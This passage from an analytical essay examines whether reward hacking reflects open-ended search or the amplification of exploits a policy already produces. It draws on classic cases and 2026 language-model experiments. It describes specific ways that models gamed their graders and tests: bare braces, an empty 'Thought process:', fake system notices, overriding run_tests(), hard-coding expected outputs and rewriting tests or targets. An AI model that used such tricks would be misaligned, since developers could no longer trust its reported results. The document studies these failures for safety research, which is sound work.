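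The best candidate for an exploit that was hard to reach is a bug in the Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops between platforms to change their colour. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained players on the game's score with a very simple evolution strategy. Each round makes 798 copies of a network with about 1.7 million parameters, adds random noise to each copy, and has each play one game. The algorithm then moves the network towards the 50 best copies, giving higher ranks more weight. By their formula, the top copy accounts for about 8 percent of the move whether it won by ten points or by a million. A freak score therefore has no more influence than an ordinary first place, whereas in the policy gradient formula a larger reward moves the network further.

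One resulting player finished the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. An untrained player could hardly have found this bug by chance, because it would have had to clear a level first. Even the agent that Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons failed to beat the first level of Q*bert. But clearing the level earns points, so training rewarded getting that far even without the bug. Triggering the bug from there may have taken only a few lucky jumps.

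Chrabaszcz and colleagues also ran a test that bears on the fourth premise, that training leaves an outcome-directed disposition in the policy. They played the trained network 30 times, with up to 30 idle moves at the start of each game, and it scored poorly in 22 of them. A network that was trying to trigger the bug should have coped better with a slightly delayed start. It seems more likely that this one had learned a sequence of jumps that happened to work from some positions. But nobody knows what triggers the bug, so it may have been impossible to trigger in those 22 games.

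| Case | What earned reward | What the learner did | Algorithm | Distance from random or early behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom in an imitation of the game | Time survived | Kept simulated monsters from firing | CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm | None at the lowest temperature; unknown for the vanishing fireballs |
| StarCraft II battles | Success in battle, with no intermediate rewards | Left the battle to the built-in AI | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Probably short: units had to cross a boundary |
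| Bicycle | Riding towards the goal | Rode in circles | Sarsa(λ) | Probably short once it could balance |
| Robot hand | Predicted human preference between clips | Blocked the camera's view of the object | Policy gradient, probably TRPO | Probably short: random movement could produce it briefly |
| Lego brick | Reaching, height of the brick, stacking | Flipped the brick over | DDPG variant | Probably short once it could reach the brick |
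| Q*bert | Game score | Triggered a bug after the first level | Evolution strategy | Long from the start, perhaps short after clearing the level |

The word "probably" appears four times in the last column because none of these researchers measured how far the exploit was from the starting behaviour. They were trying to train agents to stack bricks or play games, and the exploit was a problem to fix before the real experiment. Other exploits may have been further from the starting behaviour, such as that of the hide-and-seek agents, which broke their simulator only after several rounds of competition. But most of the famous examples fit the nearby-loophole reading at least as well as the search reading.

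The six cases also vary in how well they serve as evidence about outcome rewards. The bicycle and the Lego arm earned reward for intermediate steps, and the robot hand earned it for how a second or two of video looked. The Doom and Q*bert players learned only from a total for each attempt, but they used evolutionary algorithms, whereas the argument is about reinforcement learning. Only the StarCraft agents combined reinforcement learning with a reward for the result alone.

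### The same reward can be out of reach or easy

Popov and colleagues' other experiments show that a route's difficulty depends on the training setup. In one setup, the arm received a pure outcome reward, earned only for a finished stack, and each attempt began with both bricks on the table. Training found no route to the reward, intended or otherwise. Random movements almost never produce a grasp followed by a stack, so there was nothing to reinforce.

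They then changed where the attempts began. A controller that could already do the task ran for a random number of steps before the learner took over, so sometimes the brick was already in the hand, just above its target. The reward was still only for a finished stack, but every run now learned the whole task within a million steps, or less than an hour's experience on 16 simulated robots. In the tests, the arm again started with both bricks on the table.

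How hard an outcome is to reach depends on where the learner starts. An arm that began every attempt from scratch could not learn to stack the bricks, but one that sometimes began near the end could. Intermediate rewards also help, because they reinforce the early steps of a route before the learner has ever completed it. They can lead the learner to an exploit in the same way. The reward for reaching the brick led the arm to a position where it could easily flip the brick, and the points for the first level of Q*bert led the player to the bug.

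This complicates the nearby-loophole reading a little. An exploit may be absent from every sample of the starting policy and become likely halfway through training, because ordinary progress has moved the policy close to it. Someone who had sampled only the untrained Q*bert player would have concluded that the bug posed no risk. Whether we call the exploit a product of "search" or "a nearby loophole" depends on when in training we measure its distance from the policy.

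### Surprise in things that have no aims

Researchers in digital evolution were collecting such stories before most of these cases became famous. Their programs copy candidate designs with random changes, score each one with a fitness function and copy the best ones again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathered 32 accounts of designs that surprised the people who had chosen the fitness functions.

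One of the best known cases comes from Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures in the 1990s. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, Sims hoped for walking and selected creatures by the horizontal speed of their centre of mass. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because falling moves the centre of mass sideways quickly and a taller body falls further.

This exploit is just as surprising as the boat in the lagoon and would belong on any list of specification gaming. But it would be very strange to claim that a falling tower wants to move quickly or has any representation of speed. It is tall because its taller ancestors scored better, and it would still fall if someone put a wall in its way.

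Dharna and colleagues also describe a stranger example from Bird and Layzell's work on evolving electronic circuits. Bird and Layzell wanted a circuit that produced a steady 25-kilohertz wave, and withheld the capacitors that engineers would normally use to control the timing. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without generating such a wave. It had become a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough to pass during each 2-millisecond measurement. A designer would be unlikely to have thought to rule this out, but no part of the circuit represented the target frequency or the score.

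These examples support the third premise if "search" means search by training. Copying, varying and selecting found routes that the experimenters had not thought of, and Lehman and colleagues note that evolution does this without foresight. Dharna and colleagues point out that evolution and reinforcement learning often arrive at similar exploits. An evolutionary algorithm produced a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved without using its feet, and years later a simulated humanoid learned to slide along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is not specific to any one optimisation method, which seems right.

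The comparison undermines the fourth premise, though. If selection produces equally surprising exploits in towers and circuits that represent no outcome, then a surprising exploit in a trained policy gives us no reason to think that the policy represents one. The policy still might, since natural selection also produced James's frog, which finds its way out from under the jar. Selection for results can produce things that pursue ends and things that don't, and both kinds surprise us. We can tell them apart only by testing the finished product, for example by blocking its route.

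Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and call it a feature of the experimenter's subjective experience. They also warn that people who already know the answer overestimate how predictable it was, which is a fair defence of experimenters such as Popov and colleagues, who measured from the wrong point on a brick. But this definition of surprise means that a collection of surprises is mainly a record of what experimenters expected.

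### How the stories reach us

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on their field's mailing lists and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from the 90 submissions they received. Dharna and colleagues, who publish the text of their call for stories, asked for cases in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could be seen as unsafe. They linked to a sample anecdote to show how surprising the stories should be. They also approached some researchers directly because those researchers had already told them a good story, for instance over drinks at a conference.

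This is a sensible way to preserve stories that would otherwise be lost or become more exaggerated with each retelling. Sixteen of the 26 accounts in the newer collection are new, and the researchers involved told them first-hand. The collections are more than enough to support the second premise, which says only that such things have happened and so needs just one good case.

The classic cases are weak evidence of how often specification gaming happens, or why. Dharna and colleagues write that creativity and even mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. Their evidence is that different methods routinely find similar exploits, but neither collection reports how many projects produced no exploit. To judge how common gaming is, we would need to know how many systems people trained, how many of those had a loophole in the reward, and how many found it. People don't report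 an agent that drove a course properly despite a badly designed score, and usually nobody learns that the loophole was there.

The original papers also report failed searches. In one, the Lego arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking. Another involves the dungeon game NetHack. Dharna and colleagues explain that winning is so rare there that a reward for winning alone gives a learner nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score. Many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition then stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, an exploit that people remember better than the failed search that preceded it.

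Chrabaszcz and colleagues come closest to giving a count. They trained their own algorithm and a version of an earlier one from OpenAI on eight games, with three runs of each per game. After the longer training time, one of the six Q*bert players averaged 263,242 points, about what a player would average by scoring nearly a million in 8 games out of 30. The other five averaged between 4,300 and 16,673, so they evidently did not use the bug when tested. In most runs of the submarine game Seaquest, the player settled into diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. The researchers call this an easy-to-reach local optimum and think the algorithm has trouble escaping such optima.

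In the full results, one player broke Q*bert, five didn't, and many submarines ran out of air in another game. The Q*bert story alone makes the search seem more relentless than these results show.

### How little a good story moves the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a case should count. The updated odds of the search reading against the nearby-loophole reading equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the search reading to its probability under the nearby-loophole reading. Even striking evidence hardly changes the odds if it is about equally likely under both readings.

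The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the two readings. Under both, training should find an exploit that the starting policy already produces occasionally. The readings differ on whether training should also find distant exploits, which the starting policy almost never produces.

| What happens in a training run | Probability on the search reading | Probability on the nearby-loophole reading | Odds multiplied by |
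|---|---|---|---|
| Training finds a nearby exploit | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Training finds a distant exploit | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Training misses a distant exploit | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Someone who starts at even odds should move to about 51 percent in favour of the search reading after hearing about a nearby exploit. The circling bicycle and the hand in front of the camera belong in this row if they were as close to early behaviour as they seem. Even 26 independent cases would bring the odds only to about 4 to 1, and that result depends entirely on the small difference between 0.95 and 0.90, which nobody could defend. If the two numbers were swapped, the same 26 cases would favour the other reading by the same amount.

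A distant exploit is much better evidence, but only if we also hear about the misses. Suppose ten teams train systems with a distant loophole, one system finds it, and only that team writes it up. A reader who treats the story as the result of a single run multiplies the odds by 10 and ends up about 91 percent confident in the search reading. With all ten results, one success and nine misses, the reader would instead multiply the odds by 10 × 0.53⁹, or about 0.03, and end up only 3 percent confident, so the published report is misleading even though it is true.

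A reader who can't see the misses can correct for this only by giving up most of the evidence. If a hundred teams tried and we would hear about any success, the chance of at least one story is practically 1 on the search reading and still 0.994 on the nearby-loophole reading. The story then multiplies the odds in favour of the search reading by only about 1.006, even though the exploit was distant.

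With complete records, fairly small numbers would be informative. Two discoveries in ten runs would leave the odds not far from even, and three would favour the search reading by about 11 to 1. (This treats the runs as independent. Ten runs of one algorithm on one game would tell us less than ten different systems.)

To use this table on real systems, experimenters would have to know about the loopholes before training, which is easiest if they plant them. They would need to sample the starting policy to estimate how often it already produced each exploit, and report every run, including those in which no exploit appeared. They should repeat the sampling during training, because ordinary progress can bring a policy closer to an exploit. For Q*bert, it would have helped to freeze a player that had just cleared the first level, let it jump at random a few thousand times, and count how often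 the platforms began to blink.

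## How training amplifies exploits the policy already produces

In 2026, several groups ran roughly the experiments that the classic cases lacked. They used language models, which make it easy to measure how often a model already uses an exploit, because a researcher can collect thousands of answers before training and check each one.

Under the strongest form of the nearby-loophole reading, training can directly reinforce only what the policy samples, so the starting policy largely determines which exploits are available. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a version of this for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer. Exactly one response to each prompt earns a reward, with no partial credit. If the starting policy gives that response a small probability α, the number of attempts needed for training is roughly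 proportional to 1/α. If the starting policy does no better on that prompt than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. With ten options for each symbol, random guessing produces a particular 12-symbol response on average once in a trillion attempts.

This barrier protects a grader against long exploits that must be exact. It gives little protection against short ones, such as a single opening brace, or against the many real exploits that have equally effective variants.

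Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested four real models for the same dependence. They rewarded each model only when it produced one exact film quotation about a box of chocolates.

| Model | Produced the quotation before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.48% | 10.0% |
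| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Clay and colleagues describe a strict threshold and count the second model as a failure. But its rate rose twentyfold, so it may only have needed longer. The last row is more convincing, because the largest model did not produce the quotation once in 10,000 samples before training or after it. They also trained versions of all four models to avoid the quotation until it disappeared from their samples, and reward training did not bring it back in any of them. (Rewards for near misses can help build a route in several steps, which is a separate matter.)

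### Counting rewarded exploits

Training can amplify an exploit only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it. If the policy produces an exploit with probability p in each rollout, and the grader accepts it with probability f, then a rollout yields a rewarded exploit with probability p × f, which is the exploit's *exposure*. A training step with N rollouts yields N × p × f rewarded exploits on average.

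Suppose each training step has 256 rollouts. If the policy produces an exploit 4 percent of the time and the grader accepts it 60 percent of the time, the exploit is rewarded 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6.1, times per step on average. If the policy produces another exploit 0.3 percent of the time and the grader accepts it 90 percent of the time, that exploit is rewarded about 0.7 times per step on average, and in about half of all steps it isn't rewarded. Each reward for the more common exploit tends to make the policy produce it more often.

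Training will probably amplify the more common exploit first, even though the grader accepts the rarer one more readily. A designer who tested only the grader would see only the difference in acceptance, and so would worry more about the rarer exploit.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 patterns that fool some language-model graders. Besides the lone brace, the patterns include the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, a fake system notice and a bare claim that the answer is correct. To control how often the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced each pattern, they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made three starting policies this way, varying the mix so that each pattern made up 0.3 percent of the examples for one policy, 1.2 percent for another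 and 4 percent for the third.

They then measured how often each starting policy produced each pattern, and how often each of seven graders accepted it as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. They recorded the resulting exposures before reward training began.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four graders, the three starting policies and two problem sets, one hard and one easy. Nine more tested the other three graders on hard problems, and three used a policy with no planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers that used it had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

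That happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is propensity multiplied by the grader's acceptance rate. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate took hold first in 6 of these runs, and the pattern with the highest propensity did so in 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern to take hold ranked first on neither factor.

Acceptance alone does better at the easier task of separating the patterns that training exploited from those it didn't, though exposure still leads slightly. In the 24 runs with the four original graders, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for acceptance alone. The grader's general accuracy did not help with this task. Lyu and colleagues tested one grader that was a fine-tuned version of another and marked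 ordinary answers more accurately. Policies still exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate one in only one run.

The 12 correct predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because those runs share only three starting policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore built six more policies, each with two planted patterns that together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose pairs in which the pattern with higher exposure was lower on one of the factors that make up exposure. In one pair, the policy produced the fake system notice a little more often than the claim that the answer was correct, but the grader accepted the claim three times as often, and the claim won. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in all six runs, and each winner took hold within the range of steps they had predicted. Their timing rule was roughly that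 doubling an exploit's exposure halves the number of steps it needs to take hold.

Four further runs bear on the search reading's prediction that blocking one exploit should lead training to another. Each repeated an earlier run, but with a rule that blocked one pattern from the start. In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the grader accepted most readily, and the earlier run's winner won again. In the other two, the rule blocked the earlier winner, and a different pattern took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than that winner had. Exposure correctly predicted three of the four winners, while acceptance alone predicted none.

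So a patch delayed exploitation only very briefly, much as the search reading would predict. But Lyu and colleagues had planted the alternatives themselves, and training moved to a pattern the policy already produced. The nearby-loophole reading predicts the same result, so these runs do little to distinguish the two readings.

### Why the average answer matters

Exposure gave the wrong prediction in only one masked run, where it predicted the fake system notice. The grader accepted the notice on 30 percent of problems, but it also accepted about 26 percent of the starting policy's answers overall. Because the notice did barely better than average, the update formula hardly reinforced it. The prediction was wrong because exposure counts rewards without comparing them to the average.

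The same omission explains why difficulty mattered so much. On hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds. GRPO therefore gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard ones. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, a pattern took hold on the hard problems and none did on the easy ones. The reverse never happened. Some patterns earned more than nine rewards per step on easy problems and still went nowhere. (The two sets also drew on different sources to different extents, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.)

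The average reward also changes during training, so an exploit that spreads early can later be replaced. In one run with two planted patterns, the policy initially produced the lone brace in about 2.5 percent of answers and "Thought process:" in about 0.7 percent. The grader accepted the brace 69 percent of the time and "Thought process:" 86 percent of the time. The brace was more common at the start and took hold by step 40. Once most answers were braces, though, the average reward was close to what a brace earned. "Thought process:" still earned more than average, and it had replaced the brace by the end of the run.

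Six runs had a later takeover of this kind, and in each the grader accepted the new dominant pattern more often than the one it replaced. So a policy may well end up exploiting the grader's worst flaw even if it exploits a lesser one first. In one run, however, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had disappeared from the policy's answers before the average rose, and the first pattern remained dominant.

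### What planting the patterns hides

The takeovers depended heavily on the planted patterns. Before Lyu and colleagues planted them, only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns. At that rate, a step of 256 rollouts would contain about 0.03 matches. Even if the grader accepted every match, that would be about 70 times fewer rewards than any pattern that took hold first in the main runs earned at the start. In the three control runs without planted patterns, nothing took hold in 300 steps. If their timing rule still applied at such low rates, which nobody has tested, a takeover would take about 11,000 steps.

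The experiment therefore provides good evidence about which of several available exploits becomes dominant, but much less about how exploits become available in ordinary training.

The detectors also recognised only the 14 patterns, so the study would not have counted any other way a policy found to fool the grader. Someone who favours the search reading would want to know about such new exploits. I would not expect many from one small policy and short runs, but the study could not have ruled them out.

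### When an exploit takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied when hacking takes over rather than which exploit becomes dominant. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Their data cover 325 runs and 33 training recipes. Each recipe combines a starting policy, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate. The policies solved programming problems that had one of two loopholes. In one version, the prompt mentions that run_tests() will check the solution, and the policy can supply its own version of the function. In the other, the prompt shows a few example tests, and a program that only returns the expected answers to them earns full reward.

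Deng and colleagues found that a policy's initial rate of hacking did not determine onset. A policy that hacked more often at the start could take substantially longer to reach a hacking rate of one half than one that hacked less. With the same starting policy, onset changed considerably when they varied the order of problems, the number of rollouts per problem or the learning rate. It also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

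This is consistent with the exposure result because the two studies make different comparisons. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run, where all exploits share the same learning rate, problems and competition from honest answers. Anything that speeds up or slows down all of them doesn't change their order. Deng and colleagues compared whole runs, where these conditions differ.

Suppose policy A starts with an exploit in 1 percent of its rollouts and policy B in 0.5 percent, but B trains with four times the learning rate. If the exploit has the same advantage in both, the formula gives B's exploit twice the initial push, so it will probably take over earlier despite starting rarer. This comparison between policies doesn't affect which of A's own exploits takes over first.

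The exposure calculation already includes the number of rollouts. Going from 16 rollouts per problem to 64 quadruples the expected number of rewarded exploits in each step, and Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts could make hacking start earlier. The order of problems probably affects onset through the average reward. Hacking started earlier when training began with the easy problems than it did under many other orders, perhaps because this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions remain to compete with a hack. Lyu and colleagues also cite results from CATCH, a coding testbed in which both the initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward affected when hacking emerged.

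SimHack, a simulator by Deng and colleagues, begins with the probability that the starting policy will solve, hack or otherwise fail each problem. At each simulated step it draws some rollouts, then adjusts the probabilities for all the problems using effects learned from a few real runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. Its predictions of the median onset of hacking were off by 11.3 percent on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of the recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67.

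One recipe with a low learning rate slightly lowers the average error. Both methods had zero error on it, probably because most runs never reached onset and so were assigned the final step by default. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is about 13 percent. This is still good, and it suggests that we can predict a lot about onset from the starting policy if we also know the recipe, although a single average hacking rate is too crude a summary of that policy.

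Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four problem orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began on average 96.6 percent later with these orders than with four standard ones, although the loophole was the same.

One of their observations is harder to fit into the exposure account. With the example-test loophole, programs with ordinary mistakes often passed the examples by chance, while programs that plainly hard-coded the answers were much rarer. Both kinds earned full reward, yet hard-coding came to dominate. I suspect this happened because hard-coding carries over between problems. A lucky mistake in a grid-colouring program doesn't help with sorting strings, but returning the expected answers works on nearly every problem. Since the policy uses the same parameters throughout, a reward for hard-coding on one problem can make it more likely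 on hundreds of others, including some where the policy has never tried it. Counting how often a behaviour earns reward doesn't capture this effect, and neither does the nearby-loophole reading when applied to each problem separately.

Training may also amplify an exploit sooner when the exploit tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a grader, such as a bonus for particular words or for self-praise. In the six settings where the policy exploited the bias, it began to do so between step 68 and step 478, and later when the favoured feature rarely appeared in good answers early on. On instruction-following tasks, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, and it took hold at step 478. The favoured words were slightly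 more common in good answers than in poor ones, and took hold at step 116. Presumably training reinforces such words along with the good answers that contain them, even before the bonus has much effect, though six settings are too few to establish this. In two other settings the policy never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the behaviour, and add that longer training might have changed the result.

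### Exploits that start out rare

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post from a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, describes a simple test of how rare an exploit can be and still be amplified by training. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a bonus, not mentioned in the prompt, if a story contained a particular word. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128.

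| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that there is no rarity floor, so training will amplify even a rare hack, only more slowly. That is a fair warning about exploits in the range it tested, but the results don't support it for much rarer ones. Even if training had no effect, "Tuesday", at 0.16 percent, would appear about 20 times in 100 steps. A word that appeared in one story in a million would have only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in the whole run. The percentages for the three rarest words also match counts of 1, 2 and 3 in 640 stories. If they come from those counts, the order of the three words is mostly noise.

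Rarity caused less delay here than in the experiment with graders. "Forgotten" started out 25 times as common as "copper" but reached half of the stories only four times as fast. Lyu and colleagues found that the time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, but that rule probably does not carry over to other setups.

Training also changed more than the frequency of the rewarded word. When the bonus was for "Tuesday", which has no natural place in a story about an ancient forest, "iron" became more common by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The stories seem to have shifted from fairy tale to adventure, where a day of the week fits better. A bonus for "copper" had almost no such effect, since forest stories can easily mention copper-coloured leaves.

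In a second set of runs, the model earned the bonus for using the word "silver" and also had to pass visible checks, such as writing exactly five sentences. When it had to pass every check to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of the responses by step 38. With seven checks and partial credit for each, "silver" didn't reach that level until step 77. But it took only 47 steps when just the easiest check counted and the model passed it from the start.

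Prime Intellect found that an overly easy main task can lead to hacking, while Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems. I think the rewards explain the difference. Using the word "silver" earned a bonus on top of the visible reward, so once every response passed the visible check, only the word could still raise the score. A fake mathematics answer replaces a real one and can earn no more than a correct solution, so faking gains little when most solutions already pass.

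Instructions meant to prevent an exploit could also make it emerge sooner. When the prompt told the model not to write about metals, use of "silver" rose sharply at step 41 instead of step 64, possibly because naming the topic made the word more likely. The effect was smaller in a model with 3 billion parameters, where the rise came at step 53 instead of step 66.

A more realistic exploit started at an even lower rate than "Tuesday". In one coding experiment, a policy with 4 billion parameters could replace the function that checked its solutions, much as in the first of the SimHack loopholes. Before reward training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers, which is one attempt every four or five steps at 256 rollouts per step. The policy took up the exploit after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it hacked in about 79 percent of its answers to the evaluation problems. In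 another 14 percent, it solved the problem but still replaced the checking function.

Even if every early attempt had succeeded, the exploit would have earned only 0.23 rewards per step. No pattern in Lyu and colleagues' main runs took hold with fewer than 1.92 rewards per step, and the patterns that took hold often took about as long as the exploit did. The coding policy was trained with a higher learning rate, on a different task and with a different method of updating its weights, so a reward rate too low to establish a pattern in one training setup may be enough in another.

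In some of the coding runs, the experimenters discarded every successful hack before updating the policy, so training never rewarded one. Hacking still rose to 0.9 percent, probably because the training data still included answers that solved the problem and also tampered with the check. The nearby-loophole reading therefore needs the word "directly", since training can strengthen a behaviour it never rewards by rewarding a similar one.

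### How little it takes to make an exploit available

Lyu and colleagues planted their exploits deliberately, but *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how exploits can also be introduced by accident. In its task, the policy must combine several given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It returns one file with the problem and its solution and another with the test, and earns the main reward if the test passes. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this reward, only two learned to cheat.

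Khalifa and colleagues then took the common step of fine-tuning models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reward training. They kept about 15,600 solutions that passed the test, roughly 1.2 percent of which had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever cheated. But during reward training, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and one with 7 billion parameters eventually cheated on 96 percent of problems. When they removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning and repeated the training, that model's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly.

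In three smaller models, with the number of examples fixed at 2,000, cheating also generally started sooner when 10 or 20 percent of them showed cheating than when 5 percent did. But Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, never started cheating, even though it was given the same contaminated solutions as the others.

The best evidence here for the nearby-loophole reading is how the models cheated. The 7-billion-parameter model that had seen o4-mini's solutions cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, as some of those solutions did. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat from reward alone always changed the target and never the test.

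Nobody had shown the smaller model that trick, so its appearance supports the second premise. However, the trick seems close to an honest failure. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, the model tries to reach 57, fails with several sums, then settles for one that equals 175 and writes 175 as the target. A model that often submits its best attempt when it can't find a solution needs only one more edit to earn the reward.

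Cheating also spread to a task with a different loophole. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model originally exploited the visible tests in 3 percent of the solutions that passed them. After fine-tuning and reward training on the arithmetic task, it did so in 38 percent, mostly by hard-coding answers instead of rewriting the tests. Training apparently strengthened more than the one trick it rewarded, although the fine-tuning accounts for part of the increase and the model already hard-coded answers occasionally.

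### Whether "rare but sampled" still counts as nearby

If an exploit counts as "nearby" whenever the policy samples it at any point in training, then every exploit that training directly rewards is nearby by definition, and the nearby-loophole reading can hardly be wrong. Anyone who holds this reading has to say in advance how much sampling is allowed before an exploit no longer counts as nearby.

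An exploit could reasonably count as nearby if it appears in a sample of the starting policy's answers that is much smaller than the training run. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems, about 5 percent of what a run produces. An audit of that size would contain "Tuesday" about six times and the test-replacing hack between three and four times, with less than a 3 percent chance of missing the hack. By this standard, both were nearby. An exploit that starts at one in 100,000 would probably not appear in the audit, and if training often took up exploits like that, it would be evidence against this reading.

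None of the experiments above clearly shows this happening. In every takeover with a measured starting rate, such an audit would probably have found the initial exploit, so these cases, like other nearby exploits, barely change the odds between the two readings. Clay and colleagues never saw the quotation in their largest model, and it stayed absent, which fits the nearby-loophole reading somewhat better.

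But this reading is much less reassuring if "nearby" includes behaviour that appears in one answer out of a thousand. Such behaviour is easy to miss, though people tend to assume that someone should have noticed anything the policy was already doing. An auditor who read 4,000 programs would come across about four that replaced the checking function, among hundreds or thousands that failed for ordinary reasons. The auditor would probably mistake those four for more bad code unless they already suspected that loophole.

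## Whether reward training reaches routes the starting policy would not take

Auditing the starting policy cannot reveal a route that becomes likely only after training changes the policy. The nearby-loophole reading is weakest for such routes.

Suppose an exploit takes eight steps in a fixed order, and the starting policy takes each correct step with probability 0.1. The whole route then has probability 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million rollouts. At 256 rollouts per training step, it would appear about once every 390,000 training steps. If only the complete route is rewarded, a normal training run will almost certainly never produce it.

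Now suppose the policy also gets some reward for each step it completes. About 26 of the first 256 rollouts take the first step and score above the average, so training reinforces that step. Assume that training raises each step's probability to 0.9 before the policy starts to learn the next one.

| Steps already learned | Rollouts that also take the next step | Number out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26 |
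| 1 | 9% | 23 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 17 |
| 7 | 4.8% | 12 |

Every batch contains at least a dozen examples of the next step. Once the probability of the eighth step has also reached 0.9, 43 percent of rollouts complete a route that initially had a probability of one in 100 million. Each update depends only on rewards that some rollout has already earned, not on any prediction of the eighth step. Similarly, selection for speed in Karl Sims's experiments produced taller and taller falling towers.

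Training can work without a reward at every step. If the reward comes only after the fourth and eighth steps, the policy must first get four steps in a row right, which happens once in 10,000 rollouts, and then another four, which is nearly as common. Together these take about 25,000 rollouts, a third of what Lyu and colleagues used in a single run. The number of rollouts needed therefore depends much more on the longest stretch without reward than on the length of the route.

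A route is even harder for training to reach if one of its steps lowers the reward. Suppose the third step lowers the score and only the fourth makes up for it. Rollouts that stop after the third step do worse than average, so training makes the policy less likely to take that step. Training can get past it only if some rollouts happen to take both steps together.

When only the outcome is rewarded, intermediate steps can earn reward only indirectly, for example by beating an opponent or by also solving an easier problem. In much of the evidence, how far training can go depends on whether intermediate steps could earn reward in some such way.

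### Rare routes and impossible ones

Softmax gives every option some probability, but developers often sample from only the more probable options. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to write strategies for exploiting regulations. For each token, they limited sampling to the 20 most probable options and, starting with the most probable, kept only as many of those as were needed to reach a total probability of 80 percent.

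Suppose each step of the eight-step route is a single token, and the policy gives the usual token 85 percent and the exploit's token 10 percent. The usual token alone exceeds the sampler's 80 percent cutoff, so the sampler discards every other token. The exploit's step then has zero probability, and rewarding every stage would make no difference because no rollout would reach the first reward. But if training on other problems lowered the usual token to 75 percent, and the exploit's token was next in line and still at 10 percent, it would be sampled about 12 percent of the time.

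Some routes are possible under the starting policy but may be too rare to appear in training. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) propose the term "effective rewardable support" for successful rollouts that are likely enough to appear within a fixed number of samples. They compared models before and after training at the positions where the predictions had changed most. At those positions, between 89 and 99 percent of the trained models' top predictions were already among the starting model's top three, which fits the nearby-loophole reading well.

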